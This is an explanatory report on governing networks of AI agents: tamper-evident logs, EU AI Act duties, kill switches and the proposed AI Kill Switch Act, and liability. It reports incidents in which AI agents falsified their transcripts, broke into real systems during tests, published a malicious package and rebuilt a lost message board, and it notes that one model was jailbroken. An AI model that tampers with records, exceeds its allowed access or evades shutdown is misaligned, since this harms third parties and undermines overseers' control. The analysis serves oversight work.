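Suppose the sourcing agent asks the mill's agent to reserve 300 towels for the hotel at £5 each. The reply is slow, so the sourcing agent repeats the request twice. The mill's agent counts 900 towels as reserved, concludes that stock is running low and raises the price to £6. The hotel pays £1,800 instead of £1,500.

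All three firms kept complete logs. The hotel's log shows one request and one price. The sourcing firm's log shows three reservations for this hotel among dozens for other customers, many of whom also want 300 towels. The mill's log shows a run of identical reservations from the sourcing firm, followed by a price rise. Every entry is accurate, and each agent's behaviour looks sensible in its owner's log.

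Comparing the firms' logs may not help much, because each firm numbers its own entries, their clocks differ by four minutes, and some requests never arrived. Nobody can tell which of the reservations the mill counted were repeats, or whether real demand from other hotels had already pushed the price up.

If the hotel's agent had given the task a reference number, and the other two firms had copied it onto every message, the three reservations would be easy to match. The mill's software might also have rejected the repeats. But the number would identify only that task's messages, and the price also depended on other hotels' orders. To estimate how much the repeats added to the price, an investigator would need the mill's record of every order that morning, including those from customers outside the dispute.

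A company that runs all the agents can make them all use a common number. Separate firms have to agree on one, and in open environments an unknown agent can leave it out or make one up.

### How a log can reveal later changes

A firm facing a large claim has a motive to change its log. In a tamper-evident log, other people can detect such changes. One common design uses a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. Each new fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

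h(n) = H(h(n−1), e(n))

Here e(n) is the nth entry in the log and h(n) is its fingerprint. The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0).

Suppose the mill's 40th entry records the price rise at 10:04, and its log has 500 entries by evening. The mill sends h(500) to an outside auditor. A month later, someone at the mill changes the time to 9:58, so that the price seems to have risen before the repeated reservations. When the auditor recalculates the chain, h(40) and every later fingerprint are different, so the new h(500) does not match the auditor's copy. Deleting an entry or swapping two would also produce a mismatch.

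The auditor's copy is essential, because a mill that held the only fingerprints could recalculate them all after changing an entry. The mill should also send fingerprints often, since the auditor can't detect changes made before the first one arrives.

A match proves that the entries have not changed since the mill sent the fingerprint, but the mill may still have recorded something false or left something out. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not who changed it or what the original entry was, so the mill also needs a backup.

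### Why the agent should not write the record

In July, OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts while they were working. A hash chain would have preserved those false entries. Separate software that the agent can't access should therefore record each action and its result. The agent can still keep notes, but investigators should treat them as the agent's own account.

An agent may tamper with the record of an incident even if it doesn't want to hide anything from people. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. These agents apparently had the grader in mind, but human investigators later used the same transcripts as their main evidence.

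The copy of the message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the messages, but they can't rule it out.

Records can also disappear without anyone tampering with them. Most of the transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computers sometimes reset. OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory on 5 July also erased the agents' earlier notes. Staff who repair a system after an incident should copy its records first.

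Some agents have to edit things that may later become evidence, such as the code a coding agent works on. The agent in the British government test edited its own public posts after someone challenged them. Where agents need this kind of access, Lowenstein advises companies to keep an independent log that nobody can alter. Another firm's log can also serve as a check, since an agent that alters the hotel's records will usually have no access to the mill's.

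### Anthropic's unread transcripts

An accurate log is of little use if nobody reads it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes three break-ins by the company's Claude models. The earliest dated from April, and the evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts since then.

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had also reached the internet during tests. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July.

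In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden flag. The instructions stated that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. In four runs, it obtained login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in all four that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason.
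- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

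By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Each run involved a single instance of Claude working alone, so none of the three was a multi-agent incident. But a company that can overlook a break-in by one agent in one transcript will probably find it harder to notice one whose traces are spread over hundreds of transcripts.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. An alarm on outside connections might have been enough, because these machines were not supposed to have any.

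The July review also missed an incident. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its AI-assisted search had overlooked, including a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

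Transcripts are also hard to interpret correctly. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, as it had often written in its reasoning. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. One of the company's newer monitors would have made a similar mistake, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

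The record should therefore include an agent's written reasoning, but reviewers need to compare it with what the agent did. Anthropic could run this experiment because it still had the transcript and the model.

### What it takes to read the records

Logs can be hard to read even when investigators know an incident happened. OpenAI's copy of the message board had about 20 million files and folders. Around 1.2 million of them were agents' messages or fragments of files, which Wijk and colleagues had to piece together. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. OpenAI had to raise the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute so that they could get through the transcripts.

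The $400,000 worth of free model use comes to about $300 per transcript, although some of it went on the message board and experiments. People also had to check well over a thousand pages of analysis written by the team's AI agents. An investigation this expensive would not be worthwhile for a £300 dispute about towels.

Which records investigators receive also matters. Wijk and colleagues started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They got a much larger set, covering the great majority of agents that had used the main board, only on their third visit, and they revised their report significantly as the data improved. An outside investigator who gets only one visit may never learn what the first selection left out.

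Better logs would reduce the cost. If they recorded accurate times, senders and reference numbers, ordinary software could find the relevant entries, and people or AI agents would have to read only those. Similarly, the first scan in Anthropic's search ruled out about 98% of the transcripts. But The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says almost no other developer could manage even this search.

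### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor its operation. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

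Developers must keep these logs for at least six months under *Article 19* (activeMind.legal), and deployers must do the same under *Article 26* (European Commission). Both duties cover only logs that the organisation controls, and other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. Developers must also explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, according to the German blog datenschutz notizen.

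None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 12 does not mention messages between agents, but it may cover some of them. If a recruitment agent rejects an applicant because of a message from another agent, that message seems relevant to identifying a risk, so the system should probably be able to log it. But the three articles do not require a reference number shared between firms, and the towel-buying agents would probably not count as high-risk.

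Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence.

### Who may see the logs?

A complete log of a personal agent's work would contain many details of its user's private life, and messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. The company can limit this by storing the messages separately and putting only their fingerprints in the hash chain. It can then delete a message without breaking the chain, but later investigators won't be able to read that message. Logs can also expose secrets to other agents. In the July incident, one agent found a private key in a log and posted on the message board asking for urgent containment.

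Companies also have secrets to protect. The mill will not want the hotel to see its other customers' orders, and OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty direct quotations from its agents' reasoning. The conflict between secrecy and disclosure is sharper in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about the speed of research, not an incident. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state that they depended on evidence readers could not see.

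Public authorities will have the clearest right of access in Europe. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must give them the logs it controls if they make a reasoned request. Individual politicians may have less power. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic in August to ask for the logs of its three incidents. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complains that the company did not release them. Anthropic had claimed that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents, and Casar objects that no outsider can test this claim without the logs. He also asks who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

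In July, Anthropic said it could not yet release more than one transcript because it had to protect the affected organisations. It has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks.

The hotel and the mill could make a similar arrangement in advance. Their contracts with the sourcing firm could let a neutral investigator read all three logs after an incident and report only what is relevant, so that the mill's customer list stays private. Strangers whose agents meet on the open internet have no such contract, so they would probably have to go to court to get each other's logs. An organisation that has not noticed a break-in would not know to ask for them.

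## Can a network of agents be shut down, and who may order it?

A hotel manager who finds repeated towel orders in the logs will want to stop the agents before they place any more, but the hotel runs only one of the three agents involved. A kill switch is any means of stopping an agent or a model on command, including cutting off its access and credentials. In practice there are several things to switch off, and different organisations often control them. Experts were still considering what an emergency stop would entail in September 2026, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*

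### What there is to stop

The most direct way to halt a running agent is to end the program that feeds the model its next input. A company that hosts a model can stop running it, so that every agent relying on it gets no more replies. Narrower steps are to suspend an account, revoke a credential or block a network path, such as an agent's connection to the internet. Another option is to close a shared channel, such as a message board or a file that several agents edit.

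Who can take each step depends on the governance tier:

| What to stop | One organisation | Several under agreed rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running agent | The organisation | Each deployer, for its own agent | Each deployer, for its own agent |
| A model's service | The organisation, or the company that hosts the model for it | Each agent's model host | Each agent's model host, or whoever runs a downloaded copy |
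| An account | The organisation, for internal accounts | The firm or platform that provides it | The website that provides it |
| A credential | The organisation | The issuer, if the other firms check for withdrawals | The issuer, if there is one |
| A network path | The organisation | Each firm, for its own connections | Each firm or internet provider, for its own connections |
| A shared channel | The organisation | The operator named in the rules | Whoever hosts it, perhaps unknowingly |

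OpenAI could stop its agents in the July incident without anyone's consent, but it began stopping the tests only after a later alert, 22 days after the one on 27 June. AISI stopped its agents within about an hour of noticing their traffic, but by then they had been active for three days. In both cases, noticing the problem and deciding to act took much longer than stopping the agents would have.

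Stopping another firm's agent also depends on that firm's cooperation. The hotel can revoke the sourcing agent's permission, but that only stops the agent from buying on the hotel's behalf. If the hotel thinks the agent itself is faulty, it has to persuade the sourcing firm to stop the agent, which is easier if their contract names someone to call at any hour.

Where no common authority exists, the targeted organisation may have the most useful means of stopping the agents. Hugging Face locked out the attacking agents a week before OpenAI worked out that they were its own. This protected Hugging Face, but agents went on to take over one of OpenAI's research clusters.

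### Why stopping one agent may not stop the group

Stopping a single lead agent may be enough to shut down a network if that agent hands out all the work, but it probably won't be if any agent can pick up an unfinished job. The attack on Hugging Face continued after its main coordinators had stopped running, and the agents had earlier rebuilt their message board soon after losing it.

Some effects also outlast the agent that caused them. If the hotel's purchasing agent has set up a monthly order for 300 towels, the mill will keep delivering them after the hotel switches the agent off. Claude published a malicious package during a security test, and stopping Claude would not have removed the package from the 15 systems that had already run it. People have to find and reverse such effects separately, which is one reason to save the records before shutting anything down.

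If the hotel's agent runs on one company's model and the mill's agent runs on another's, neither model provider can stop both agents. A wider shutdown closes some of these gaps, but it affects people who had nothing to do with the problem. Cutting off the whole service behind the sourcing agent would stop the repeated orders, but also every other task that customers run on that model, such as translating letters or scheduling nurses.

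Even a narrow stop can do damage if it comes at the wrong moment. If someone stops the purchasing agent after it cancels the hotel's old towel contract but before it signs the new one, the hotel has no towel supplier.

### Ten agents and a six-hour decision

Delay matters most when the number of agents is growing. In a hypothetical case, ten agents are working through a backlog of hotel bookings, and a configuration mistake makes every agent start one helper each hour. An alert arrives at noon. The engineer on call is unsure whether this is a fault and phones a manager, who wants to hear from the legal department first. They agree to stop the agents at six o'clock. After *t* hours, the number of agents is:

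10 × 2^t

The number of agents doubles every hour, from 20 at one o'clock to 640 at six. A decision to stop them at five would have left half as many to stop. By six, stopping them one at a time may no longer work, because a team that stops 100 agents an hour will fall behind as the others start several hundred more. The team would then have to cut off something all the agents need, such as the credential for the booking system.

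A rule that automatically paused the group at 50 agents would have triggered at about 2:20, while the manager was still waiting for the lawyers.

Real growth is less regular. OpenAI's main message board went from one agent to 53 in its first three hours, much faster than doubling every hour. At that pace it would have had about 2,800 agents after six hours, but it didn't reach 1,200 until 13 July, the fifth day. A fixed growth rate is therefore a poor forecast over several days, but the early growth shows how much larger a network can become during a few hours of indecision.

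### Circuit breakers on stock markets

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses activity automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. US stock exchanges adopted such rules after the crash of October 1987. The current ones compare the S&P 500 index with its closing value on the previous day:

- After a fall of 7%, all US stock trading pauses for 15 minutes.
- After a fall of 13%, it pauses for another 15 minutes.
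- After a fall of 20%, it ends for the day.

The first two pauses apply only before 3:25 p.m. In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the 7% rule paused trading on four days, and the market never reached the second threshold. The thresholds were higher during the Flash Crash of 2010, when the first pause required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The index fell by slightly less than that.

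A separate rule covers individual shares. For most large companies, exchanges block trades priced more than 5% above or below the average of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, they pause trading in that share for five minutes.

Badly set thresholds can make market disruption worse. On 24 August 2015, the rule for individual securities caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses. Many affected funds that hold baskets of shares, and the repeated pauses made it harder for traders to judge what a fund was worth. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and an early close after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Critics argued that the thresholds were so close together that investors rushed to sell after the first, for fear that they would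 be unable to sell after the second.

Exchanges have two advantages over anyone who wants to pause AI agents. They run the market they are pausing, and everybody accepts price as the thing to measure. A company could track the number of its agents, their spending or their requests per minute. A limit on requests would soon have stopped the agents that flooded Anthropic's test system. But a limit of 50 agents would also have paused Anthropic's harmless attempt to have 80 agents write a fantasy game.

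A circuit breaker also stops only the activity its operator has authority over. In the Flash Crash, a five-second pause steadied the futures contract that had fallen first, but individual shares elsewhere kept falling. If the sourcing firm's software pauses its agent, the mill's agent may treat the sudden silence as a drop in demand and change its prices again.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a company runs 10,000 groups of agents a day and one of them goes badly wrong. The company's circuit breaker catches 99% of dangerous groups but also pauses 1% of harmless ones. On a typical day it will pause about 101 groups, about 100 of them harmless.

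This can still be a good rule. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that a pause would prevent and *C* the cost of a needless pause. Pausing is worthwhile on average if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Here *p* is about 1%. If a needless pause costs £200 in late work and a justified one prevents a loss of £50,000, the left side is £500 and the right side is £198, so the company should pause. But if the only available response were to shut down a model's whole service, and a needless shutdown cost customers £10 million, the right side would be £9.9 million. The same alarm can therefore justify pausing one group for ten minutes but fall far short of justifying a full shutdown.

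It therefore makes sense to automate small pauses that are easy to reverse and leave large ones to people, who need a deadline so that they don't take six hours to decide. The calculation leaves out the effect of false alarms on staff. If they see a hundred false alarms for every real one, they may start approving restarts without looking, and the circuit breaker then only delays the harm.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

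The US government has already forced a company to withdraw models that were in use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the practical effect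 a "global kill switch" and writes that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the Amazon report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little, because the other models remained available.

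On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

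CEPA argues that the shutdown order, which was meant to stop cyberattacks, hurt the people defending against them, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China, yet applied to all foreign nationals. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not its code or weights (the numbers that make up the model). The Commerce Department had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department might reply that a foreign company could train a copy on many answers, but according to the essay, that is probably not enough to make access an export. The company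 Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later.

The withdrawal shows that a company willing to comply can remove a hosted model worldwide within hours. It is weaker evidence about runaway agents, because the government objected to what people could get the model to do.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a dedicated shutdown power. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company only if it meets three conditions:

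- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It makes the system available to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Purely personal, academic or non-commercial services would be exempt. The bakery chain would not be covered just for running an ordering agent, but the company whose model the agent uses might be. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year.

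Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. The ability to suspend patterns of use could help against groups of agents, since one pattern can run across many accounts. DHS would also have to consider the risk that a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an older version.

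DHS could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
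- a "loss-of-control scenario".

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting and changing safety restrictions without permission. The definition does not require actual harm. Read literally, it might cover a shop's service agent that gives unauthorised discounts to improve its customer ratings.

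Before issuing an order, DHS would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and could require anything from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where practicable how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and report to Congress. Companies would also have to report covered incidents to DHS.

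A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, the higher maximum would be about 15 times its daily revenue from the system.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it.

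### Would it have covered the July attack?

The bill's wording does not fit the Hugging Face break-in or the June withdrawal well, although Lieu's office says it addresses the problems behind both. All four kinds of covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The bill defines red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to find a system's weaknesses, as testing in a "controlled environment", so DHS could argue that the exemption ended once the agents reached Hugging Face's real servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could answer that the test was still running. The bill also covers only technology that a company makes available to others, and nearly all the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

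The June case is doubtful for a different reason. A user who bypasses a model's safeguards may have found a serious weakness without the model pursuing any goal of its own. DHS might argue that the model was disobeying its developer in a high-stakes context, but Anthropic would surely dispute this because it considered the technique minor.

Harm from interaction between agents is even harder to fit into the legal categories. In the flour weekend, the bakery's agent tried to avoid running out of flour and the miller's agent tried to quote realistic delivery times, as their owners intended. Even a much larger failure of this kind would not be a loss-of-control scenario if each agent kept to its intended goal. It could still count as unintended conduct, but only after ten deaths or $100 million in damage, which is too late for an emergency shutdown. If the agents ran on different companies'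 models, DHS would also need grounds for an order against each company.

### The stop button in EU law

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the system's output. The article also requires them to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated results, which matters because an overseer who trusts the system completely is unlikely to stop it in time.

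The safe-state requirement addresses cases like the hotel whose agent was stopped after it cancelled one towel contract and before it signed the next. A stop procedure could let the agent sign the new contract first or restore the old one. The towel agents would probably not count as high-risk, but a hospital that uses a high-risk system to prioritise emergency patients would need a similar plan, such as handing the queue to a nurse.

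Article 14 gives the stop button to the people using the system. The American bill would instead let the government order a company to act. Other parts of the EU Act also allow authorities to restrict dangerous systems or withdraw them from the market. Article 14 does not require one organisation's button to stop another's agents. If a recruitment firm halts its own agent, a job board's agent may continue to send it applicants.

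The EU has postponed this requirement along with the logging duties. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to explain how developers can comply. A useful standard for agents would have to define a safe state for cases where other organisations' agents are waiting for an answer.

### Should the government hold the switch?

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) argues that the American bill is needed because no law currently requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. Lieu also wants the government to have "clear authority and process" and calls the government's use of export law in June awkward. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster.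 Companies would find it easier to sell agents for important work if customers knew that someone could stop the agents.

Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That result is little help with the harder choice of who should be able to order a shutdown, and on what evidence.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave three things dangerously unclear: who orders the shutdown, what is shut down and when it is justified. The bill is fairly clear about who gives the order, since it names the Secretary of Homeland Security and the officials to consult. It allows a wide range of measures, with only the word "proportionate" to guide the choice. It is weakest on when a shutdown is justified, because a loss-of-control scenario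 can include anything from an agent that takes over a power station to one that misuses discounts.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order. DHS would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Asking DHS to reconsider would not suspend the order, so the company could lose a week of business before DHS answered. This is sensible in a real emergency, when a five-day delay could defeat the order's purpose, but costly if the order was a mistake. The appeal provisions mention only the company, so a hospital that depended on the model would have to find another legal route.

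Even so, this is more process than Anthropic had in June. Anthropic's statement supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided the process was fair, transparent and grounded in technical facts. The company and the government therefore disagreed less about whether such a power should exist than about how officials had used it. Rozenshtein likewise argues that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress must set standards and a defined process.

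There is a realistic risk that officials will abuse the power. The June order came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over another government measure against it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and says it is hard to tell whether the motive was safety or a wish to crush a company the administration disliked. The bill's provisions for court review and reports to Congress would make it riskier for officials to misuse the new power. But freedom-of-information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit under the bill, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge an order. The bill's text also does not stop the government from using export controls again.

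The government's other rules for advanced models are also hard to examine. The Trump administration reportedly finalised a framework in early August but did not publish it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

Other critics think a mandatory switch would itself be dangerous. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen call the scenarios behind the bill good science fiction but bad policy. An opinion article in CyberScoop compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device that gave the US government built-in access and was found to have a serious flaw a year later. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the bill would not give the government direct access to anyone's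 model. The company would carry out the order itself, and companies that host models can already turn them off. The sounder worry is that a criminal who got into the company's controls could cut off every hospital and bank that used the model, so the company would have to protect those controls as carefully as the model itself.

### Models beyond the reach of an order

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The newsletter writer adakonig argues in *The Wrong Lever* that an off-switch works only on models whose owners obey. A hosted model has an owner who can be contacted and log-ins that can be revoked, but a downloaded copy can run on a stranger's computer. The American bill is about hosted services and similar mechanisms, so it might not cover a developer that only published its weights, although DHS would have to consider how companies release weights when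 it updated the definitions. The shutdown power remains useful because the most capable models are still hosted. But using it too often could push cautious customers, as well as reckless ones, towards models that nobody can take away.

National borders impose a similar limit. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. The remark quoted in the title points to the problem that a British switch would not stop systems built in the United States.

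Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. They studied the case where this option makes most sense, a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the government would probably have to go to court. It might also struggle to find the right building, and backup power could keep a data centre running, as it did for some data centres in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. A group of agents spread over several data centres would be harder to stop, because officials would need to find every site and would cut off other customers at each one. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system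 and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

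## Who pays when several agents together cause damage?

Suppose a British company owns a warehouse in California and needs its power off for one day. Its agent sends an electrical contractor's agent an order for "06/07", meaning 6 July, but the contractor's agent reads the date the American way, as 7 June. The contractor's agent finds a switching company in an online directory and passes the job to that company's agent. The switching company's agent can see that freezers next door run on the same supply, but it cuts the power anyway. The freezers belong to a fish wholesaler, which had hired a generator for 6 July and loses $900,000 of frozen fish.

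The wholesaler has no contract with any of the three firms, so it has to rely on tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm even from strangers. It could try three routes:

| Route | What the wholesaler must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A firm owed it a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm it should have foreseen | Showing what each firm should have checked |
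| Product liability | An agent is a product, it was defective when it left its maker's control, and the defect caused the loss | Each agent may work properly on its own |
| Responsibility for an agent's acts | A firm had enough control over the agent, which did something wrong while doing its job | Software can't commit a legal wrong |

### Was anyone careless?

Duty is easy to establish in a negligence claim, since a firm that cuts off electricity should consider the effect on its neighbours. Foreseeability is also less of an obstacle than it may seem. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that a court asks whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the type of harm. The wholesaler therefore has to show only that someone could have predicted that a badly timed power cut could spoil food, not that anyone could have predicted a mix-up between two date formats.

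Breach is harder to establish. Since a 1947 case about a runaway barge, American judges have sometimes compared the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose the switching company could have paid $20 to have someone phone the neighbours before each job. If one job in 10,000 would otherwise cause a $900,000 loss, the call prevents an expected loss of $90, so skipping it was careless. If the rate is one in 100,000, the expected loss is only $9, and skipping the call was reasonable. But the switching company may have no idea which rate is right, because the rate depends on how other firms' agents write their dates.

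The wholesaler could also look at how each firm chose and supervised its agent. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, compare this with negligent hiring and supervision of human workers. The contractor is probably the easiest of the three firms to criticise, because it let its agent hire a stranger's agent and approve a power cut without a human reviewing either decision.

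The wholesaler has a stronger claim because it lost fish, which are physical property. Courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, such as a day's missed sales. Many of the losses that trading agents cause, including higher prices, would be purely financial.

### Was an agent defective?

Product liability can be strict, but Gabison and Xian point out that software resembles both a product and a service, and that agents become more like services as they gain autonomy. American courts usually judge services under a negligence standard.

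Even if the agents count as products, it is unclear which one was defective, because "06/07" correctly means 6 July in Britain and 7 June in the United States. The wholesaler's better argument is that an agent built to deal with strangers should spell out the month, or ask, before doing something irreversible. In many American states, a design defect claim requires proof that a safer design was available, and here one plainly was.

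The developer of the contractor's agent might reply that it supplied only one part of the system. Courts have rules for companies that assemble products from other companies' components, but Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that these rules are based on the assumption that somebody chose the components in advance. The contractor's agent chose the switching company's agent while doing the job. A court would have to decide whether the developer of the contractor's agent had "assembled" a product that includes the switching company's agent, even though the developer may never have heard of that agent.

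### Is a firm responsible for whatever its agent does?

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them well. If a human clerk at the contractor had carelessly misread the date, the wholesaler would only have to prove the clerk's carelessness. But an AI agent owes no duty of care, so strictly speaking it can't breach one. Gabison and Xian add that an agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and that current AI agents can't.

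A court could treat the agent as if it were an employee, or treat its acts as the firm's own. Either way, the wholesaler would have to connect each firm to the right agent. The warehouse owner would say that it never hired or controlled the switching company. With human firms, this is often a good defence, because a client is not usually liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor.

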